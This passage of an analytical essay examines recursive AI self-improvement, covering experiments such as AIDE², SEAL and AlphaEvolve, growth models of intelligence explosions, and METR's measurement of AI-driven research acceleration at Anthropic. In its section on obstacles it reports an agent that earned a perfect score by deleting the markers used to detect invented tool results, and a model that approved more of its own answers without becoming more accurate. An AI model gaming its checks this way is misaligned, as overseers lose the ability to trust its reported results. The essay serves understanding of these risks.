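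Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, chose a task closer to the one that matters for an intelligence explosion. Their company, Weco AI, makes an agent that does AI research by repeatedly editing a program to raise its score. They had a system called AIDE² rewrite a stripped-down version of this agent. It tried 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by Weco's own product, which people had spent two years developing. The final agent also matched or beat the product on four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting, a subject not used in the search.

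A good research manager might have made some of the same changes. The original agent kept polishing its best solution, whereas the final agent pursued several approaches at once and regularly tried a new approach on the current best. The final agent also sent the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Since each agent had a fixed budget in dollars, it could then afford more attempts.

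However, Weco's human-designed product proposed all 99 rewrites, so the improved agents did none of the editing during this run. Srikanth and colleagues tested self-editing separately, in what they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first half of the run try to improve itself, and had Weco's product try to improve the same agent, with three runs of 50 steps for each editor. Final scores averaged 0.780 when the agent did the editing and 0.782 when Weco's product did. The agent reached that level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to show a real difference. Both averages are close to the 0.778 from the main run, so there may have been little left to gain on these tasks with this model.

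Gains also shrank in *The Trinity* (2026), which kept the model fixed and improved the software around it over four rounds. The first round helped most, and the other three together added 9.4 points on the benchmarks used for practice and 6.4 on new ones.

A percentage score must eventually level off, because it can't exceed 100%. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a frozen model also faces an eventual ceiling, and that running many copies with different prompts and tools does not remove it. That ceiling may be far off, though, because an agent can, for example, write a script that isolates a test and reuse it in later rounds to check repairs it couldn't check before.

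### Retraining the weights

An AI system can get past the limits of a frozen model by changing the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes notes on its implications, and a training program adjusts the weights to fit the passage and the notes. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If the notes led to good answers, the system trains the model to write more notes like them, so the model practises how to learn.

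| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before practice | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after practice | 47.0% |

The model did get better at improving itself, but most of the gain came in the first two rounds of practice. Zweiger and colleagues think it quickly settled on a good style of note, which breaks a passage into simple facts. When the model studied one passage after another, each update also made it forget some of what it had learned from earlier ones. Testing one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, which is slow for a method that has to try thousands.

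In a second experiment, a small model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the model could solve them with the right training. With the best settings people had found, the model solved all eight.

A more recent system changed both its software and its weights. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent scored 82% on a test of factual knowledge, then edited its harness and reached 85%. The edited agent wrote 48 training examples for a new version of the model, which scored 88%. Here the improved system did make the next improvement, but two gains of three points each are too few to show a trend. Scores on other tests sometimes fell when the score on the target test rose.

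### Training code, architecture and chips

The best public evidence for the deeper levels comes from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, Gemini models helped speed up the training of their own successors.

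The whole training run became only 1% shorter, which implies that this piece of code accounted for about 5% of the training time. It would take 69 improvements of 1% each to halve the length of a training run. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's compute, and removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. Each gain is small, but the gains add up, and each is large in absolute terms for a company with so many computers. AlphaEvolve also reduced the time needed to tune this kind of training code from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

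A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent as a regular tool in designing the company's next chips. It gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code had probably been tuned less than Google's. If so, this kind of self-improvement is easiest where people have done the least tuning.

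There is much less to report about architecture. Google DeepMind mentions that AlphaEvolve is advancing "neural network building blocks" but gives no results. On training methods, Srikanth and colleagues mention earlier work that used automatic search to find new rules for updating weights, including one called Lion in 2023. People then decided where to use these rules.

### Obstacles to self-editing

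A model can't simply look inside itself and fix what is wrong. Its weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can yet explain in detail what most of them do. The model has no better access to its weights than a person has to their own neurons, so self-editing works by trial and error. Even the harness can become hard to follow. AIDE² added a rule meant to stop the agent from picking a solution with a lucky score, but Srikanth and colleagues found that the rule had never changed a choice.

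Trial and error depends on tests, and luck can make a useless change look like progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens when a loop tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. If every score contains independent random error, the loop will accept about four changes on average, and its recorded score will rise by 2.5 times the typical error. AIDE² accepted seven changes out of 99 in its main run, and two and four in two further runs. Those counts alone are weak evidence of progress, so the results on outside tests matter much more.

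A gain on one test may also be smaller on another. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks it used during the search but only 16.5 on the full set. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agent developed on Polyglot with two other models, it gained just over one point with each. By contrast, the agent developed on SWE-bench raised a newer Claude model's score from 19% to 59.5%. According to *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), several other studies have found that improvements to a harness carry over only partly to new tasks.

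A system can also learn to cheat. Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop the model from inventing the results of tools it had never used. They detected invented results by looking for special markers in the agent's records, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

It is harder still to show that a system has become better at improving itself. In most loops, the editor and the thing it edits change together, so gains may shrink because the system is near its ceiling even if the editor is getting better. A proper test gives an old editor and a new one the same starting system and the same budget, as the ignition test did. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of the 26 that claimed a better editor, only four had made this comparison. Among the 90 that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, only 22% had checked the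 results of running the whole loop more than once. (In a sample that people coded by hand, the share was 14%.)

Deeper changes take longer to test. AIDE² could try a new harness about every two hours, but a laboratory eventually has to train a large model to find out whether a new architecture works at that size. It can try the idea on small models first, though the benefit may disappear at full size. Zhang and colleagues left retraining out of their experiment because of the computing it would need.

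### Whose self is improving?

An obvious objection to calling any of this self-editing is that people chose the goal, designed the test and paid for the computers in every case, which looks a lot like ordinary research with better tools. Eryk Salvaggio raises this objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), and suggests that what counts as the "self" depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. Salvaggio also quotes a technical paper's argument that every improvement loop depends on some signal that stands in for human judgement. Programs and mathematical answers provide such a signal because a computer can check them. In Salvaggio's view, it doesn't follow that models are getting better at the other things they would need to do to improve themselves.

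As evidence, Salvaggio cites a study in which AI agents worked on research questions from papers that had been submitted to a 2026 conference but not yet published, and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they were bad at deciding what evidence would settle a question and at abandoning approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio compares a loop with no outside input to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The comparison fits systems that grade their own work, such as one Chen and colleagues describe, in which the model approved more and more of its own answers while their accuracy stayed the same. It fits AlphaEvolve less well, because a model's opinion of a program doesn't change how fast the program runs.

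Salvaggio's question has a different answer for each system. The Darwin Gödel Machine edited its own harness but not its model, archive or tests. In AIDE², an agent running on Anthropic's Claude edited one running on Google's Gemini, so "self" applies only loosely. With AlphaEvolve, the "self" that improved was Google, including its engineers, data centres and chip designers. The objection is therefore mostly right about what has happened so far.

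But it doesn't show that the process must be slow. If the "self" is a whole laboratory, it can improve its own tools, as Intel did, but it can also replace the models that do part of its thinking with better ones. Yudkowsky has this difference in mind, and it holds whether the old model builds the new one alone or a thousand people use the old model to build it. Experiments with a frozen model can't show how much this difference matters, because they hold fixed the part that people could never change in themselves.

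## How much teamwork loss can a self-improvement loop bear?

When a laboratory replaces its AI systems that do research with better ones, progress in AI also enlarges the research workforce. Jones's equation, which economists fitted to human research, can describe this loop. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the simplest version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought.

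Suppose AI models do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, $C$. Let $A$ be their efficiency, meaning how much research they do with a given amount of compute. If a new model does the same work with half the compute, the laboratory can run twice as many copies. The AI workforce is therefore $L = C \cdot A$, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

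If $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 1 and efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. If $\lambda$ is larger, the extra workers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and the growth rate rises. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the growth rate falls. In all three cases, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

The table compares three degrees of crowding. In every row $\beta$ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

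| $\lambda$ | Progress lost per worker when the workforce doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% | 19% shorter | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 29% | the same | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 34% | 7% longer | 13.9 years |

In the top row, the doublings take 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … years, which sum to about 5.3, so on paper infinitely many of them fit into that time. In the bottom row, progress keeps slowing, though efficiency still rises a thousandfold in 14 years. Only $\lambda$ differs between the rows, so poor teamwork alone can prevent an intelligence explosion.

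With $\beta$ at 0.5, the loop can bear a loss of up to 29% of output per worker each time the workforce doubles. Evidence from human groups falls on both sides of that limit. In the open-source projects that Gote and colleagues studied, output per developer fell by 13% to 21% with each doubling of the team. In the firms that Fort and colleagues studied, doubling research spending brought only 20% to 39% more patents, a loss of about 30% to 40% per dollar. Both figures are imperfect evidence, because the first measures changes to code rather than discoveries, and the second measures individual firms' patents rather than a whole field's progress. The limit also falls as $\beta$ rises, from 43% at 0.2 to 13% at 0.8.

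The letter $r$ means different things in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$, while many economists use it for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. Both are above 1 when progress accelerates, but their values differ. In the top row, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.6. The ratio alone doesn't determine how sharp the acceleration is. With $\lambda$ at 0.16 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the ratio is again 1.6, but each doubling is only 4% shorter than the last.

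Crowding matters even before the loop's first cycle. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI systems could do expert research at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. A thousandfold increase in the workforce would make progress 250 times as fast if $\lambda$ is 0.8, but only 16 times as fast if it is 0.4. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ over such a large increase, and Bloom and colleagues suspected that crowding is worse when research expands suddenly.

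### Naam's shrinking gains

In Naam's calculation, which he offered against a fast takeoff, intelligence reaches a ceiling for reasons unrelated to crowding. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, by analogy with the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it can do twice as much design work, but that yields a successor only $\sqrt{2}$ times as intelligent as itself, a gain of 41%. The next two gains are 19% and 9%, and all the gains together only double the first AI's intelligence.

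The ceiling comes from an unstated assumption that every generation gets the same amount of time and designs its successor from scratch. In Jones's equation, researchers build on what their predecessors found. If Naam's AIs did that too, his square law would correspond to a $\lambda$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 2. Intelligence would then rise by the same amount every year, with no ceiling, although each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

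Naam's conclusion that there would be no takeoff therefore still holds after the correction, provided that the square law is right. That law is the weak point of the argument because it comes from chemistry, and the available estimates for AI software put $\beta$ much closer to $\lambda$ than to $2\lambda$.

### More workers, faster workers and abler workers

Crowding matters much less when researchers are sped up than when more are added, as the projections for chip research showed. Suppose a laboratory uses each gain in efficiency to speed up its AI researchers instead of running more of them. If everything they do speeds up equally, including meetings and experiments, $\lambda$ drops out of the feedback and the exponent becomes $2-\beta$. Progress then accelerates whenever $\beta$ is below 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, each doubling would take 29% less time than the last, however badly the researchers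 crowd one another.

Yudkowsky uses the term "serial causal depth" for the number of events that can happen one after another. Engineers couldn't invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and nobody could invent the transistor before learning about electricity. Yudkowsky thinks Intel could have doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, but it hasn't. He infers that the company expects its largest future gains to come from discoveries that depend on the ones it is making now.

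Computers have far more serial depth than people. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 could carry out a hundred times as many steps, one after another, in a day. A remark contains much more thought than a processor step does, so the comparison shows only how much room there is for faster thinking.

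*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies this idea to AI research. Liang divides work into routine decisions, which AI agents can handle, and novel ones, which must be made in order because each breakthrough depends on understanding the last. If a tenth of scientific work is novel, Amdahl's law implies that adding agents can make science at most ten times as fast. But an AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year of novel work in under four days. Liang therefore expects any great acceleration to come from faster thinking rather than from more agents working in parallel.

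The strict ordering of insights is an assumption, and Liang's own model of organisations relaxes it by letting several people divide the novel work and finish sooner. Several researchers can also look for the same insight at once, which improves the chance that one of them finds it early. Liang's argument is a good reason to expect a low $\lambda$ for original work, but not zero.

Faster thinking helps only if researchers don't have to wait for something else. Yudkowsky suggests checking whether their equipment sits idle. Most laboratories close at night, so the researchers' brains must limit progress more than the instruments do. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. AI laboratories have every reason to keep their chips busy day and night,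 which makes them more like observatories.

Making researchers more capable is different from adding more of them or making them faster. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

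In Tadepalli's model, an explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to rise fast enough. Efficiency has to rise fast enough to supply more AI labour. Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, has to rise fast enough to keep the remaining human tasks from becoming a bottleneck. Faster growth in one can't make up for too little in the other. By Tadepalli's formula, if AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output about sixfold at most. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

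*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a rough comparison between making a model more able and running more copies of it. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One extra point appears to be worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies, though the studies behind this range are out of date. The comparison may also undervalue ability, because a better model adds no extra copies to coordinate and may find an approach that every copy of the old one would miss.

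### Estimates for software research

As with human research, we can estimate only the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ from steady growth. This ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. A ratio above 1 means a fully automated loop would accelerate.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that researchers seldom have frequent measurements of software progress, with computer chess as one exception, thanks to the engine Stockfish. For chess, *Estimating Idea Production* puts the ratio at 0.825, slightly too low for acceleration. Simply dividing one growth rate by the other would probably have given a much higher figure, which is worrying because many of the other estimates rely on that shortcut or on weaker data.

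Estimates for AI itself are mostly higher. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) examined computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large enough to include ratios below 1. Forethought also found that the ratio could be above 1, based on similarly imperfect evidence.

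Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress. Other assumptions give slower acceleration. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a ratio of 1.25 and derives a $\beta$ of 0.32 from a $\lambda$ of 0.4. With those values, each doubling takes only about 5% less time than the last.

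The ratio depends heavily on how fast AI software is improving, which researchers dispute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled each year, because the staff of leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips have grown at about that rate. The table combines this assumption with the efficiency growth estimates they collected.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied ratio $\lambda/\beta$ |
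|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| The whole development process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| The whole process, a later estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These estimates support anything from a loop that quickly loses momentum to one that accelerates sharply. To account for this range, Tadepalli ran the two-condition model many times with different plausible inputs. The central estimate of the return was 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. An explosion followed in 49% of the runs. It occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows.

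Most of these figures describe a laboratory where AI does all the research, but Cunningham and colleagues also calculate what today's partly automated laboratories would need. If the ratio is 1, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A generous reading of engineers' reports gives about 9%, though the figure has probably been rising.

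### Is compute for experiments the bottleneck?

The simplest model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, but those researchers also need the same chips for experiments to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

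Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 50 large experiments a month. If it has too few researchers to design them, hiring more will help. Once it has enough, adding a million more would still leave it with 50 large experiments a month. The extra researchers could help only by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. People disagree about how far such thinking can replace compute.

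Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on leading AI companies to try to measure how easily research labour and compute can replace each other. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. When it is well above 1, a laboratory short of compute can make up for it with more research labour. When it is near 0, the two work like trucks and drivers, and more of one is useless without more of the other. In their baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. A second model, which used the same data but allowed for experiments that grow along with the largest models, gave an elasticity of about 0. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their measures of research compute and wages are limited.

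So the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, but researchers can already predict some features of large training runs from very small ones, and better research might improve those predictions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Randomly varying how much staff and compute teams get is a more expensive option.

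Compute could also limit the gains from ideas that have already passed their tests. Some improvements to AI software help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If many future improvements are like this, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would find better methods that it couldn't fully use. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two stages of training each use half the compute and AI researchers can improve only one, reducing that stage's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency.

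A shortage of compute resembles crowding, because in both cases extra workers add little. Faster researchers could avoid much of the loss from crowding, but if compute were short they would only start waiting for chips sooner. More capable researchers could avoid some of both losses by picking the experiments most worth running.

### How long each turn takes

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, as if every improvement helped the researchers immediately. In practice, a new training method helps them only after the laboratory has trained a model with it. Ord shows that this delay, called the generation time, changes what kind of growth is possible.

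Suppose each turn of the loop takes six months and squares the system's ability, which starts at 2 on some scale. Ability rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536, a gain of more than 30,000-fold in two years. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but ability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of turns fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the turns get shorter but always take at least, say, a week.

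A mathematical singularity requires infinitely many turns of the loop in a finite time, so the turns must shorten fast enough that their total time stays finite. Halving the length of each turn is fast enough, but turns of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are not, because their total grows without limit. If the turns do shorten fast enough, even small gains per turn would produce a singularity, as long as the gains add up without limit.

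This changes the first example in this section, with $\lambda$ at 0.8, where the equation gave infinitely many doublings in 5.3 years. Suppose each turn produces one doubling and no turn can take less than three months. The loop reaches that floor after seven doublings, or about four years. From then on efficiency doubles every three months, so it grows exponentially, 16-fold a year. If later turns produced more than one doubling each, growth would keep accelerating, but still without a singularity.

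Three months is a realistic length for a turn of the loop that includes one of the largest training runs, which Chan and colleagues note can take that long or more. Laboratories can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Changes to the software around a model take far less time, but Ord expects these quick loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same, since each covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

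Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit using the reproduction number from epidemiology. If the reproduction number is 1.5, an improvement leads to 1.5 times as much further improvement in the next cycle, and its effects compound. But however much research a laboratory does in each cycle, the effects can't grow by more than that factor per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year with six-month cycles. This growth can also be temporary, because the reproduction number falls below 1 if improvements become too hard to find.

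In Burtsev's model, laboratories can also gain from collaboration. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so neither could sustain acceleration alone. If each passes on improvements to the other at a rate of 0.4, the pair has a combined reproduction number of 1.1, and their progress accelerates. An industry could therefore enter an intelligence explosion even if no company in it could do so alone.

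Ord expects AI progress in a successful loop to accelerate as machines shorten each turn, then settle into a much faster exponential once the turns can get no shorter, and eventually level off. None of this requires a singularity, and Ord warns that the loop could be dangerous even without accelerating progress. If AI research became ten times as fast and stayed at that rate, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each one.

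## What has AI-assisted AI research shown so far?

Ord's model starts from a laboratory where AI does all the research. No laboratory has reached that point, but AI already does enough of the work at leading companies that outsiders have begun to measure the effect. The most detailed public measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff.

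### How much faster is Anthropic's progress?

METR compared the growth in scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The comparison included models that Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
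|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. The figure across all developers is lower, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

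METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today. If progress went from 1 unit a year to 1.9, AI would have supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions.

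METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its reasons are redacted. The finding is important if true, because many economists expect compute for experiments to be the limit. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, so the speed-up so far has come from people and AI working together. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

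In a companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why doubling progress takes far more than double the research

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour.

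AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software, and AI assistance directly speeds up only the software part. Suppose each part contributed one unit of progress a year before AI assistance. If compute still contributes one unit, software has to contribute three, triple its earlier rate, to double the total from two units to four.

Software progress depends on experiments as well as researchers. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so if compute for experiments doesn't rise, software progress grows only with the square root of research labour. Tripling software progress then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the increase in labour at four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

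Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so after several months, keeping the same pace takes more labour than it did at the start. Cotra guesses that the figure today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, but such surveys are weak evidence. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

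Cotra's tenfold increase means each researcher does everything ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because of crowding.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this reasoning gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute, which is just part of the total. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With research compute fixed, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If research compute rises in step with labour, tripling both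 is enough.

Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after allowing for this extra compute. The argument relies more on Anthropic's incentives than on figures for its research compute. If much of the speed-up came from extra chips, the improvement loop is weaker than it would be if METR's 80% were right, because better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run, whereas a company has to buy or rent more chips.

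### Does one fast year show continuing acceleration?

METR compared two periods, which can show that progress sped up but not that it is still speeding up. Suppose Anthropic's score used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 20. If it rises by 20 again next year, AI has caused a single jump to a faster pace. Progress is still accelerating only if the next gain is more than 20.

Cotra notes that AI has to help more each year just to maintain the new pace, because the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate while the difficulty of making discoveries rises faster than before. Doubling the pace again would take much more help. The table extends Cotra's arithmetic, assuming that training compute and software once contributed equally, that compute for experiments stays fixed and that ideas get no harder to find.

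| Overall progress, relative to the original pace | Software progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |

Going from twice the original pace to four times would take more than five times today's research labour. That is possible, since better models can add labour much faster than hiring can, but the first doubling doesn't guarantee the second.

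Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep progress speeding up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. METR's assessment doesn't test this condition, because those inputs kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a loop can meet the condition for a while, then stop when some input runs short.

### More code than finished software

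Individual output can rise a lot without the group's output rising as much. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed batches of code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't raising the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number began to rise only when each developer started using AI, regardless of the date of the order, and took about nine months to double. Longer hours explain little of the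 increase, since developers were active on only about one more day a month.

If a team spends a fifth of its time reviewing code and AI doubles the number of lines, review takes up two-fifths of its time unless people read less carefully or let AI do some of the checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for signs of reduced human review in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A second person had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their code already got less review than other people's before agents arrived,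 but the fall since then suggests that human review is not keeping up with the amount of code.

Even if review keeps up, Amdahl's law limits the gain in finished software from faster coding. Suppose coding makes up half the work behind a release and becomes three times as fast, while the rest, including deciding what to build, fitting the pieces together and testing the result, takes as long as before. The team then produces only 50% more releases.

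This problem affects METR's estimate less than it affects counts of code, because the estimate measures the finished models. If Anthropic's staff really do work ten times as fast, progress has only doubled because they still have to wait for experiments, coordinate and move on to harder ideas as the easier ones run out. The doubling is still large enough to show that more than the volume of code has increased.

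### Agents on open-ended research

Most tests of AI research give an agent a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which Salvaggio cites, instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the people who wrote those papers grade the results, a method it calls shadow evaluation. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute.

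The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The graders rejected both papers. A second model with different surrounding software failed in the same ways. The sample was only two questions, and the graders may have preferred their own approach to the problem, though they also knew it far better than an ordinary reviewer would.

The study came out in August 2026, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. METR finished its work at the end of October and still found no highly significant autonomous contributions at the core of model training, so the weakness probably remained. *Into the Unknown* (2026) will make it easier to compare successive models, because it provides 15 open scientific problems to test them on. An agent receives a published paper, its code and data, and a direction for further work suggested by one of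 its authors, and must produce a follow-up paper. One of the two marking schemes covers the honesty of the work. Since a human expert chooses the direction, the test gives only weak evidence about whether agents can choose good questions themselves.

### Will progress keep accelerating?

Ramez Naam, who used Intel as a counterexample in 2014, returned to the subject in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but argues that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In his view, keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, and better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. Cotra makes nearly the same point about the need for ever more help from AI but draws a far more alarming conclusion.

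Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, but METR's data on unreleased models, published six weeks later, have weakened that claim. He also estimates that the loop falls far short. His diagram of the loop draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose rough figures put it short by a factor of less than two. Estimates that far apart can't rule out an intelligence explosion, as Naam partly concedes when he calls for better data.

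An intelligence explosion needs a self-improvement loop that runs without people, produces larger gains each time and doesn't lose efficiency. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, expects friction to undermine all three conditions (*Lossy self-improvement*, 2026). Adding agents and compute also adds repetition and waste, much as it does in the experiments on copies of one model.

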